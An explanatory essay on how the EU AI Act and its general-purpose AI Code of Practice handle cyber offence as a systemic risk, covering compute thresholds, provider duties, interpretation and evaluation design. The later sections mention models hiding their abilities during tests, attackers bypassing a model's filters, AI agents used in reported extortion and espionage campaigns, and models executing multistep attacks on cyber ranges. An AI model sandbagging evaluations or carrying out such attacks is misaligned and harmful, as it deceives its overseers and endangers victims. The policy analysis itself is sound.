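# Cyber offence as a systemic risk under the EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice: duties without casualty or dollar thresholds

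## The law, the Code and who must follow it

The AI Act, adopted in June 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns AI systems in particular uses, such as hiring or medical devices, but one chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many distinct tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk". This is a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these models. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that details how developers can meet the chapter's rules. Every developer that relies on the Code for a model with systemic risk has to assess "cyber offence", the risk that the model enables large-scale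 sophisticated cyber-attacks. Neither the Act nor the Code attaches a number of deaths or a sum of money to that risk.

Suppose a developer wants to sell access in Europe to a new model that is unusually good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Both security teams and criminals would want it. The developer's duties under EU law depend first on how much computation was used to train the model, rather than on its ability to aid cyber-attacks.

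### Which models the systemic-risk rules cover

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts access through an API (a connection through which other software can call the model), downloads, cloud services and integration into an app as placing on the market. It also counts internal use that is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the Union. So a developer that thinks its model too dangerous to sell, but runs it behind a service that Europeans use, may still have duties. Article 2 excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Act's current text, including that article, is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy.

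Whether the stricter rules apply depends on Article 51. There are two ways in, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*. A model may have "high-impact capabilities", which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Or the Commission may designate it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, because its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Judging capabilities takes time and invites argument, so the Act adds a presumption: a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers). By the usual rule of thumb, training costs six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text would just cross the line:

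6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵

The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice for a planned training run can therefore be due before the model exists.

A developer can contest the presumption by submitting arguments with its notice that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. The burden is on the developer, and the model stays under the rules if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission's guidelines tie such arguments to the model's capabilities. This route therefore suits the developer in the example poorly, because its model's capabilities are the problem. A developer whose model came under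 the rules by designation can also request a reassessment, but only with new reasons and no earlier than six months after the decision.

The threshold of 10²⁵ operations sorts models by training compute, which tracks cyber risk only loosely. Under a recital to the Act that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, training compute is just one of the relevant approximations for a model's capabilities. A very large model with mediocre hacking skills is presumed to be covered, and a developer following the Code must still assess it for cyber offence. A much smaller model tuned to break into networks might not be covered until the Commission designates it, and if it can do little else, it may not be a general-purpose model at all. The threshold determines who must do the assessment, but the Act sets no corresponding figure for how much harm would be too much.

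In a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the Code's safety chapter said they had drafted it for about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the compute threshold might soon cover far more, with estimates of hundreds of models above it within a few years. Their suggested remedies included raising the threshold, giving developers a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption, and looking at measures other than compute. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but it was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text a year later.

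### The four duties in Article 55

Once a model falls under the systemic-risk rules, Article 55 of the Act places four duties on its provider, meaning the company that develops the model and puts it on the market.

1. It must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm.
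2. It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
3. It must keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.
4. It must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and for the physical infrastructure it runs on.

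The last duty concerns cyber-attacks on the model itself, whereas cyber offence concerns attacks carried out with the model's help. The two are connected because if a thief copies the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), an attacker could use the model without going through the filters and account checks on the developer's own service.

For the developer with the flaw-finding model, the second duty, to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", is the hard one. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that it is unclear what this means in practice. Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or how much risk may remain afterwards.

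These duties are in addition to those that apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Article 53* lists technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Developers that release their models under free and open-source licences are exempt from some of these requirements, unless the model carries systemic risk. Publishing the weights of the flaw-finding model would therefore not exempt it. A developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before release.

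### What the Code is, legally

The Code is meant to fill that gap between duty and practice. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. The final version came out on 10 July 2025. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third, Safety and Security, is the relevant one for cyber offence and is only for the few providers whose models carry systemic risk.

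Signing the Code is voluntary. A developer that signs may use it to show that it complies with Article 55. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. The Commission also promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty.

Following the Code does not create a legal presumption that a developer complies with the Act. Article 55 reserves that presumption for European harmonised standards, the formal technical standards that are meant to take over from the Code once they exist. CSET therefore went further than the law when it described the benefit of following the Code as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume compliance. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, includes among its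 objectives the recognition that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Adherence gives a signatory a strong argument that it complies, but it could in principle carry out every measure in the chapter and still be in breach of the Act, though that seems unlikely to happen often.

A developer that does not sign the Code still has all four duties. It must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which in effect means building its own case from scratch. CSET thought the Code would still signal the depth and rigour that regulators expect. That is probably right, since a non-signatory is unlikely to persuade the AI Office with a cyber assessment much less thorough than those its signatory competitors submit.

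### Who has signed

Euronews (2025) reported that 26 companies had signed by 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. The European Commission listed 28 signatories in April 2026. By September 2026, its official page for the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, listed 21. Eight companies, including Lawise and Virtuo Turing, had left the list, and one, AI Studio Delta, had joined it. The large developers all remained: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The total means little for cyber risk because the Safety and Security chapter applies only to signatories that have a model with systemic risk.

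xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is a special case that matters here. It signed the Safety and Security chapter alone. In a statement that The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) quoted, the company said it supported AI safety but found other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It has to show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. On cyber offence it is in the same position as OpenAI or Google.

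Meta, the most prominent company to refuse the Code, announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, complaining that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". It was still missing from the list of signatories in September 2026. Meta did accept a different European code of practice in the summer of 2026, but that one covers the labelling of AI-generated content, not systemic risk, as De Biase (2026) explained in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*. According to Κωστάκη (2026), in *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν*, a report for the Cyprus News Agency, the Commission confirmed on 30 November 2026 that Meta had told it about the coming EU release of an AI agent called MUSE. If the model behind MUSE falls under Article 55, Meta will have to defend its handling of cyber risk without relying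 on the Code.

### What a signatory does

Before release, a signatory identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again from the first step. Between these full rounds, it runs lighter tests at points chosen in advance, such as after a given amount of training compute. It also monitors the model after release. Bad results from the tests or monitoring, or an incident, can trigger another full round.

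The signatory sets this out in two documents. One, the Safety and Security Framework, covers its general method. The signatory describes and justifies its risk tiers and its criteria for accepting risk, and outlines the safeguards each tier would require. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far, and explains whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence over its decision to go ahead. The signatory must reassess the Framework at least every twelve months after a release, and sooner if it has reason to think the Framework no longer works or its staff are not following it.

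A signatory must confirm its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and no later than two weeks before release. Suppose the developer in the example learns on 1 March that its training run will cross 10²⁵ floating-point operations. It must notify the Commission by 15 March, and if it does so on that day, it must confirm its Framework by 12 April. If it wants to release the model on 1 April, it must confirm the Framework by 18 March. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirmation.

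The second document, the Model Report, covers a single model and goes to the AI Office. It contains the developer's detailed reasons for judging that model's risks acceptable and the record of the analysis behind them. The developer of the flaw-finding model would have to argue in this report that what attackers could gain from the model is tolerable. CSET noted with some regret that signatories publish only summaries of the two documents, and only under limited conditions.

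The developer makes the important choices in both documents, setting its own tiers and deciding what risk is acceptable. The Code adds a requirement to do so in advance and in writing, for a reader with legal powers. CSET saw the value in this, because a company that has fixed its criteria beforehand cannot quietly loosen them as a release date approaches.

### When the rules apply

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Its powers began on 2 August 2026 for new models and begin on 2 August 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties started, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. Because the date depends on the model, the AI Office can investigate a developer's new model now but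 cannot enforce the duties on the same developer's older model until August 2027.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, which delayed the obligations for high-risk AI systems by 12 or 16 months. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, found that the amendments rolled back nothing that was already in force. The text of Article 55 is the same as it was in 2024.

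The extra year for older models probably matters little for cyber offence. An open letter to EU leaders from civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers argued that models acquired dangerous cyber-attack capabilities only in 2026, led by Anthropic's Mythos (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Models first released in 2026 get no grace period. By late November the Commission had already asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents.

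## Deciding whether a cyber risk counts as systemic

The developer with the flaw-finding model has to assess systemic risks, so it needs to know which misuses of the model are systemic. A gang using it to stop card payments in several countries for a week would clearly be a matter for the AI Office, while a teenager using it to get into a classmate's email would be committing a crime, but hardly one for that office. Most of the misuses the developer will worry about fall between these cases. To judge them, it can use the Act's general definition of systemic risk and the Code's clause on cyber offence.

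### The definition in Article 3(65)

Article 3(65) of the Act defines a systemic risk by three conditions, each a matter of degree. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the model's developer through the companies that build on the model to the people who use their products.

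The more workable reading of "specific to" is that advanced AI capabilities must make a risk materially worse. The phrase cannot mean that the risk must exist only because of advanced AI. Ransomware and state hacking are older than language models, so no cyber risk would qualify, yet recital 110, in the Act's explanatory preamble, names offensive cyber capabilities among the risks that need attention. Its examples are ways a model could help people discover vulnerabilities (flaws in software that an attacker can use), exploit them or put them to operational use. Neither the article nor the recital specifies how much worse the risk must become.

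What counts as "high-impact capabilities" also changes over time, because the most advanced models set the standard. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, called the definition recursive. The European Commission has likewise described systemic risks as those of the most advanced models "at any given point in time". Suppose writing a working exploit for a published flaw was a frontier skill two years ago, and dozens of cheap models can do it now. The exploits do as much damage as before, but the risk from any one new model is no longer obviously specific to high-impact capabilities.

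In their statement on the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led its drafting called this part of the definition the core component and asked the Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. The Commission's guidelines, issued the following week, gave indicative criteria but no exhaustive list or method for determining systemic risk, according to *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* (2025), a client note from the law firm Paul, Weiss. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists the Commission's guidelines under the Act up to July 2026, and none of the later ones is specifically about the meaning of systemic risk.

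Harm to safety or to society can count as a "significant impact on the Union market", as can economic harm. The attacker and the first victim may be anywhere in the world, as long as the consequences reach the EU. Annex XIII of the Act, which guides the Commission when it designates models, mentions 10,000 registered business users as a measure of reach. That figure is of little help with cyber offence, because a model with a few hundred customers could be very dangerous if one of them is a capable criminal group. The developer has to base its case on the harm the model could cause instead. Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* discusses a paper by Theodoros Karathanasis, who argued that the similar phrases "high-impact" and "significant impact" could lead readers to confuse the source of a risk with the extent of its effects.

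Before release, a model has usually caused no actual harm, so the decision depends largely on what harm is reasonably foreseeable. The developer's own tests change its legal position, because once its staff have seen the model take over a simulated company network, it can hardly claim that an attack on a real network was unforeseeable.

The Act's requirement that a systemic risk can spread "at scale across the value chain" is hard to apply to cyber-attacks. A computer worm spreads through networks and shared software, whereas the Act's value chain consists of businesses that use the model. The Act also leaves unclear whether the risk or its effects must be able to spread. Appendix 1.2 of the Code settles this for signatories by applying the phrase to the impact. An attack that passes from one supplier's software to thousands of its customers would then seem to qualify, but the theft of one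 company's designs probably would not, unless other companies depended on them.

Such ambiguity is common in the chapter on general-purpose models. Christoph Winter, director of the Institute for Law & AI and general editor of a legal commentary on these rules, has said that many of the most consequential provisions allow "more than one reasonable interpretation".

### Why a signatory cannot leave cyber offence out

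A signatory does not have to show that cyber offence meets the definition in Article 3(65) before adding it to its list of risks, and cannot leave it off by arguing that it falls outside the definition.

Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, a signatory compiles candidate risks from the five broad types in Appendix 1.1, which match the kinds of harm in Article 3(65). It examines their nature and sources and decides which ones are systemic. Whatever it decides, it must also include the four "specified systemic risks" in Appendix 1.4, which are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the four as requiring particular attention, which understates their status because they are compulsory.

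A developer that has signed the Code cannot write "not applicable" under cyber offence, even if its large model is very poor at hacking. Its entry can be short, since the Code's recitals allow the degree of scrutiny to vary with the risk. A developer that has not signed is not bound by Appendix 1.4 and would have to reason directly from Article 3(65) of the AI Act, though the Act's recital 110 would make it hard to leave cyber risk out.

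The general search for risks also covers cyber harms that fall outside the clause on cyber offence. The examples in Appendix 1.1 include risks to critical sectors or infrastructure, to economic security and to privacy. If the developer decides that a certain kind of online crime is too crude to count as cyber offence, it still has to ask whether that crime is a systemic risk under one of those headings.

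Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of systemic risk, of which offensive cyber capabilities are the most obvious for cyber offence. Others include the model's ability to operate autonomously, its access to tools, how easily people can run many copies at once or remove its safeguards, and the risk of its theft. The signatory should also consider the balance between offence and defence, including the number of malicious actors and how capable and motivated they are. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that several of the listed sources, such as adaptive learning and collusion with other AI systems, correspond closely to the problems AI agents pose. This matters for cyber offence because an agent that can try an attack, see it fail and try another is more dangerous than a chatbot that explains how to carry one out.

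Carey worried that the Act places its systemic-risk duties on models, although a model does harm only as part of a system with tools and an interface. The Code partly closes this gap, because its recitals call for assessments to include, as far as reasonably foreseeable, other software that someone may integrate the model into. For the developer in the example, this means considering the flaw-finding model as attackers would run it, connected to scanning tools and with plenty of computing power.

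### The clause and how its wording changed

Appendix 1.4 describes cyber offence as "[r]isks from enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems", such as critical infrastructure. It also covers two forms of uplift, meaning what an attacker can do with the model beyond what was possible without it. The model may significantly lower the barriers to entry for malicious actors, or significantly increase the potential impact of offensive cyber operations. The appendix gives automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use and attack scaling as examples.

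The drafters reached this wording in stages. According to Mondaq's *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the November 2024 draft described cyber offence as risk related to offensive cyber capabilities, such as the exploitation of security vulnerabilities. Almost any hacking skill would count under that description. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) limited the risk to capabilities that could enable "large-scale sophisticated" attacks and added the reference to critical systems. The drafters also clarified that capabilities are not risks in themselves and pointed out that many of the same capabilities matter for beneficial uses.

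The main definition in the final text of July 2025 no longer mentions capabilities and covers only what the model enables. The two forms of uplift are also new since the second draft, which mentioned lowering barriers to entry under chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but not under cyber. The drafters thus narrowed the clause with two adjectives, then widened it again with a second sentence that uses neither.

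The Code's glossary defines neither "large-scale" nor "sophisticated". Scale could refer to the number of victims, the number of countries or the size of the consequences. Sophistication could refer to the technique, such as an exploit for a flaw nobody else knows about, or to the organisation of a long campaign of ordinary steps.

A glossary entry offers a rough comparison for sophistication, although it was not written to explain cyber offence. It describes the outsiders against whom a signatory must protect its own model as equivalent to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major existing attack infrastructure. If the flaw-finding model lets two amateurs do in a week what such a team does in several months, it would be odd to call the resulting attack unsophisticated.

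The clause covers more than attacks on "critical systems", which it lists as an example. Under the glossary, "including" introduces a non-exhaustive list of the minimum that a term covers, so a signatory has to consider attacks on critical systems and on other targets too. A large and skilful attack on online shops is within the clause even though nobody's life depends on them. The Act defines "critical infrastructure", in terms borrowed from an EU directive, as assets and systems that are necessary for providing an essential service. "Critical systems" is broader and has no definition, so a widely used piece of open-source software might well be one.

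The same rule applies to the second sentence, which starts with "This includes". Both forms of uplift it lists are part of the minimum, and either is enough because they are joined by "or". A model can provide one without the other. For example, a model that walks beginners through a break-in lowers barriers but may not help a military hacking unit. That unit may benefit greatly from a model that finds flaws in obscure industrial controllers, even if beginners have no use for it.

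### Doubtful cases

Recital (i) of the Code sets out how to interpret Appendix 1 when its meaning is in doubt. Signatories should read the appendix in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and of the definition in Article 3(65). The recital also favours purposive interpretation, which means reading the text so that it serves its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. An argument that an attack on a power grid is not "sophisticated" because the attackers used a stolen password should therefore fail, at least if such an attack is likely enough to matter. There is no formula for weighing probability against severity, for example when comparing a remote chance of a national blackout with a near-certainty of many small frauds.

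Appendix 1.2 helps a little more. It names three essential characteristics of systemic risk, which restate Article 3(65), and six contributing ones:

- the risk grows with the model's capabilities
- it grows with the model's reach
- it can materialise faster than people can respond
- it can set off chain reactions or other systemic risks
- the damage is hard or impossible to reverse
- a few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm.

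The Code does not require a minimum number of the contributing characteristics or weight them. The characteristics are more useful for explaining a judgement than for reaching one, but they help with several difficult cases.

Suppose that 5,000 petty criminals each use the model to break into one small firm through a well-known flaw, and that each extorts €20,000. The total is €100 million, but no single attack is large or sophisticated. On a literal reading, this falls outside the main definition. The drafting history supports that reading, since the drafters added both adjectives to a clause that had lacked them. But the clause's second sentence mentions lower barriers to entry and attack scaling, which describe this case fairly well. Whether the case counts should probably depend on what the model contributes. If the model picks the victims, adapts the exploit to each and runs thousands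 of break-ins at once, the campaign as a whole is both large and sophisticated, even though the individual break-ins are not. If it only gives 5,000 people advice they could have got from an older model, the harm is hardly specific to high-impact capabilities. The developer would then have to consider it outside the clause, as a possible risk to economic security.

Two of the contributing characteristics, chain reactions and harm out of proportion to the number of events, suggest measuring an attack's scale by its consequences. Counting victims instead would exclude an intrusion into a single clearing house for bank payments, despite the harm that would follow. Judged by consequences, the clearing house is a clear case, as is a software company whose updates go to thousands of customers. A months-long operation to read one law firm's emails is not large-scale, even if it takes more skill.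 Espionage against a ministry is harder to place, because it could do serious harm to public security without disrupting anything or causing measurable losses.

Crude attacks on critical systems are also hard to classify. Ordinary ransomware, bought online and barely modified, might close the only hospital in a rural district. The target is critical, but in the main definition the words "including on critical systems" qualify attacks that are already large-scale and sophisticated. The developer could rely on the second sentence if its model made such attacks significantly easier for people who could not manage them before. The case for a significant impact on the Union market would still be weak if only one hospital were affected, but it would be strong if the model enabled amateurs to attack every hospital of that kind, which is the more realistic worry.

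The word "significantly" needs a baseline, and the Code does not name one. The developer could compare an attacker who has the model with an attacker who has no AI at all, with one who has the models already on the market, or with one who has the developer's previous model. "Specific to the high-impact capabilities" favours a comparison with what weaker models already offer. But a baseline that moves with every release can hide a large change. If each new model cuts the time an attacker needs by 15 per cent compared with the one before, no single step may look significant, but after five models the attacker needs less than half the original time:

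0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44

A signatory reading the Code in good faith would also report the comparison with a fixed starting point. It would make such estimates using the scenarios and tests in the next stage of the work.

### Why there is no figure

The drafters at first planned to put more numbers in the Code. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) set out a hierarchy of measures, sub-measures and key performance indicators (KPIs), but the drafters said they had lacked time to write the missing indicators. The second draft included sample KPIs. One was the percentage of identified risks for which a developer had defined an unacceptable level, and another was the percentage of risks for which the Model Report compared the situation with and without safeguards. Both had a target of 100 per cent.

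The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) no longer included the indicators. It said that the reporting commitments had been "sharpened" instead and that indicators should not be expected in the final version. This change did not remove a measurable standard for cyber harm, because the two sample indicators measured whether a developer had completed its paperwork. A developer could have scored 100 per cent on both, however it defined an unacceptable cyber-attack.

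The opening statements and drafting principles of the three drafts do not mention a threshold for deaths or damage, or explain why there is none. In them, the drafters wrote more generally that they wanted to avoid unnecessary proxy terms and metrics, because developers might find ways around them, and that they wanted a text that would stay useful as the technology changed. It is reasonable to infer that they would have had the same doubts about a harm threshold, but they did not say so.

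The Code may also lack a harm threshold because the Act already defines systemic risk, though this too is an inference. In a note in the second draft, the AI Office said that systemic risk is a fundamental notion of the Act and that everyone must interpret it uniformly, including developers that never sign the Code. It suggested that parts of the list of risks might belong in its own guidelines instead. A threshold of, say, €500 million in the voluntary Code would have given signatories a narrower definition than the one in the law. The Act's compute threshold is no precedent for a harm figure, because its purpose is to identify models. Under the recital that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and associated risk.

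The Code uses figures to describe an attacker, such as the ten-person team, that a security team can plan against. A damage threshold for a model that is not yet on the market would instead apply to a forecast. Two honest analysts could estimate the likely damage from the flaw-finding model at €50 million and €5 billion. A developer could exploit that range by choosing assumptions that keep its estimate just below the threshold. Some of the worst outcomes, such as the loss of state secrets, also have no obvious price.

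A precise figure in a rule can also become outdated when the theory behind it changes. Carey cites the EU's rules on the mesh size of fishing nets, which were meant to protect stocks by letting small fish escape. Scientists later questioned whether it was wise to catch the large fish, which produce large offspring, and leave the small ones.

The argument for a numerical threshold is mainly about who decides whether a risk is systemic. Filodiritto's *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* criticised the wide latitude developers would have to judge whether election manipulation met the threshold, and called it risky to leave so critical an issue to a code of practice. The same criticism applies to "large-scale sophisticated", as the doubtful cases show. Carey argued more broadly that systemic risk in the Act is an open-ended category that postpones the real decision and leaves much of it to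 the companies that create the risk. But he also criticised the Act's compute threshold, which in his view gives no real guidance on what systemic risk is.

A harm figure would at least measure the right thing, unlike the compute threshold. The developer and the AI Office could still disagree about how much harm to expect from the flaw-finding model, but they would be estimating the same quantity. At present, one may be considering the number of victims and the other the skill of the attack.

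### Objections to the list of risks

Cyber offence has been on the compulsory list in every version of the Code, while other entries have changed. The first draft had six risks, including automated AI research and large-scale discrimination. The second had five, after the drafters moved automated research under loss of human oversight. The third had four and no longer included discrimination.

Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, objected to the selection from the start. In its comments on the first draft, *EU AI Act*, it argued that the list over-represented remote and speculative risks, followed definitions put forward by some large developers, and shut out smaller developers. In a second post with the same main title, *EU AI Act* (2025), written after the third draft, it made an exception for cyber offence, which it called "by far the most concrete" of the four risks. It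 argued that developers could measure and mitigate this risk, with specific, plausible scenarios to guide them, and that small developers could reduce the cost by working together. It wanted the other three risks moved to an optional list, at least until the next review of the Code.

The drafters replied, according to Hugging Face's report of their published answers, that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules and that newcomers with fewer resources would get a lighter process. Hugging Face did not accept this, because small teams were increasingly building models as good as the best. The chairs' later warning about the compute threshold makes the estimate look low. But Hugging Face's objection is to the burden of the assessments, and it does little to show that companies should not have to assess cyber offence.

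Carey, by contrast, thought that developers would confine systemic risk to what they could quantify and model by technical means, and he cited the demotion of fundamental rights to the list of other risks for potential consideration. The second draft's selection criteria give his view some support, since they included whether a developer could meaningfully assess the risk and whether there was already an established practice for doing so. Cyber offence fits both criteria well because security researchers have long tested tools against real software. Discrimination is harder to assess in a model that has not yet been put to any particular use. The final Code still lists fundamental rights among the types of risk that every signatory must consider, with non-discrimination and privacy as examples. After considering them, a signatory can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that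 kind, but for cyber offence it must carry out the full analysis before reaching any conclusion.

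## Building attack scenarios and estimating the risk

Cyber offence is on the developer's list of risks, but "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" is too broad a category to test a model for directly. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* divides the assessment into steps. The developer writes scenarios (Measure 2.2), gathers information that does not depend on the model (3.1), tests the model (3.2), works out how it could lead to harm (3.3), and estimates how probable and severe that harm would be (3.4). The steps may overlap, and the developer may add a new scenario after a surprising test result.

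### What a scenario has to fix

Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate" scenarios for each systemic risk and leaves their number and detail to the signatory. "Criminals use the model to attack hospitals" might meet this requirement, but it gives testers little to work with. A usable cyber scenario specifies the attacker, the target, the stage of the attack at which the model helps, the attacker's access to the model, and what the attacker could do without the model.

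*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a report led by the research organisation SaferAI, classifies attackers on a five-level scale, from hobbyists to the most capable state hacking units. The middle level is almost exactly the ten-person team that the Code requires signatories to protect their own models against, so a developer can reuse an existing description.

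The target affects both the chance of success and the damage. The stage of the attack matters because a model may be excellent at one stage and useless at the next. If a gang already has more ways into company networks than it has time to use, a model that is better at finding flaws will not bring it many more victims.

Access can mean an ordinary account with the developer's filters in place, an account whose owner has bypassed them, or a stolen copy of the weights. Murray and colleagues assume full access throughout because, they argue, determined attackers could get past the safeguards of the time. The scenario should also name what the attacker could use instead of the model, including older models, ordinary hacking tools and services sold on criminal markets.

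In an invented scenario for the flaw-finding model, criminal groups of about ten people extort mid-sized European manufacturers by shutting down their systems. They access the model through ordinary accounts, evade its filters, and use it only to find weaknesses in the victims' software. Without this model, they would use older models and bought tools.

The developer cannot write a scenario for every possible attack. Murray and colleagues narrowed the possibilities to nine by favouring attacks that have been common, dropping unrealistic ones and near-duplicates, and keeping only those where they expected AI to help. This is a sensible use of limited staff time, but it favours kinds of attack that have already happened, and they concede that their method cannot handle wholly new ones. The Code's recital on precaution, by contrast, asks signatories to extrapolate from current trends when they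 identify risks.

Companies' own safety frameworks tend to have the opposite fault, according to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley. A company that watches for spectacular feats, such as a fully automated break-in to a network with every security update installed, may overlook steady improvement in ordinary attacks. Spectacular attacks can also far exceed anything on record. The *Threat Modeling* page of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, summarises a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe on catastrophic attacks on the US power grid. Such an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week, about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyber-attack on a grid. The developer probably needs scenarios of both kinds, because evidence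 about frequent, limited attacks is of little use for assessing rare, enormous ones.

### Evidence from outside the model

Measure 3.1 lists ways to gather background information, including literature reviews, market analysis, incident databases, forecasts and expert interviews. How much a signatory gathers depends on the risk.

Past incidents are the obvious starting point for the extortion scenario. Jackson and colleagues describe two that Anthropic reported in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, with demands of up to $500,000. In the other, AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in a state-sponsored espionage campaign. The first incident suggests that more people could attempt such attacks, and the second suggests that each group could run more of them. Neither provides a success rate. Attackers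 publish little about their failures, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

Damage is also hard to estimate. *Who Pays?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports ransoms of $4.4 million from Colonial Pipeline in 2021, $15 million from the casino operator Caesars in 2023 and $19 million from a law firm in 2026. But a ransom is only part of the cost, and perhaps the smaller part. In Murray and colleagues' model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, recovery costs a victim about $650,000 on average, roughly four times the expected ransom.

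Market analysis shows what attackers could already do with other models. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, of how far downloadable models trail the best ones on cyber tasks.

### What cyber evaluations measure and miss

Under Measure 3.2, the developer must test the model with at least state-of-the-art methods, including open-ended exploration as well as fixed tests. Appendix 3 requires the testers to get as much out of the model as the attackers in the scenario could. For the extortion scenario, they would have to use the model as skilfully as a ten-person professional gang, with similar tools. They need adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and must reduce the risk that the model hides its abilities during tests. Under the Code, at least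 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. To claim the second exemption, the developer must foresee no materially different scenario for the new model, and the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks. A developer can more easily claim that nothing has changed if its scenarios are few and vague, so the AI Office should read them before accepting the claim.

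Many cyber evaluations are puzzles, such as capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string of text. Anthropic has reported results on Cybench, a set of 40 such tasks, when releasing models. Other benchmarks use real flaws for which companies once paid rewards. These tests are easy to repeat and compare, but their quality varies. Murray and colleagues used only two of the two dozen cyber benchmarks they looked at, because many of the others relied on multiple-choice questions or on a language model to mark the answers. Developers have also tried to make their own testing more systematic. For example, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) of Google DeepMind developed a framework for evaluating offensive cyber capabilities.

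A cyber range, which is a simulated network of connected machines, comes closer to a real attack because testers can see whether a model manages a whole sequence of steps. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that frontier models with explicit instructions and network access have carried out multistep attacks by themselves on ranges without active defences. The models cannot yet complete an entire attack alone against a well-defended target. The paper's sources include an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that the UK institute published in April 2026.

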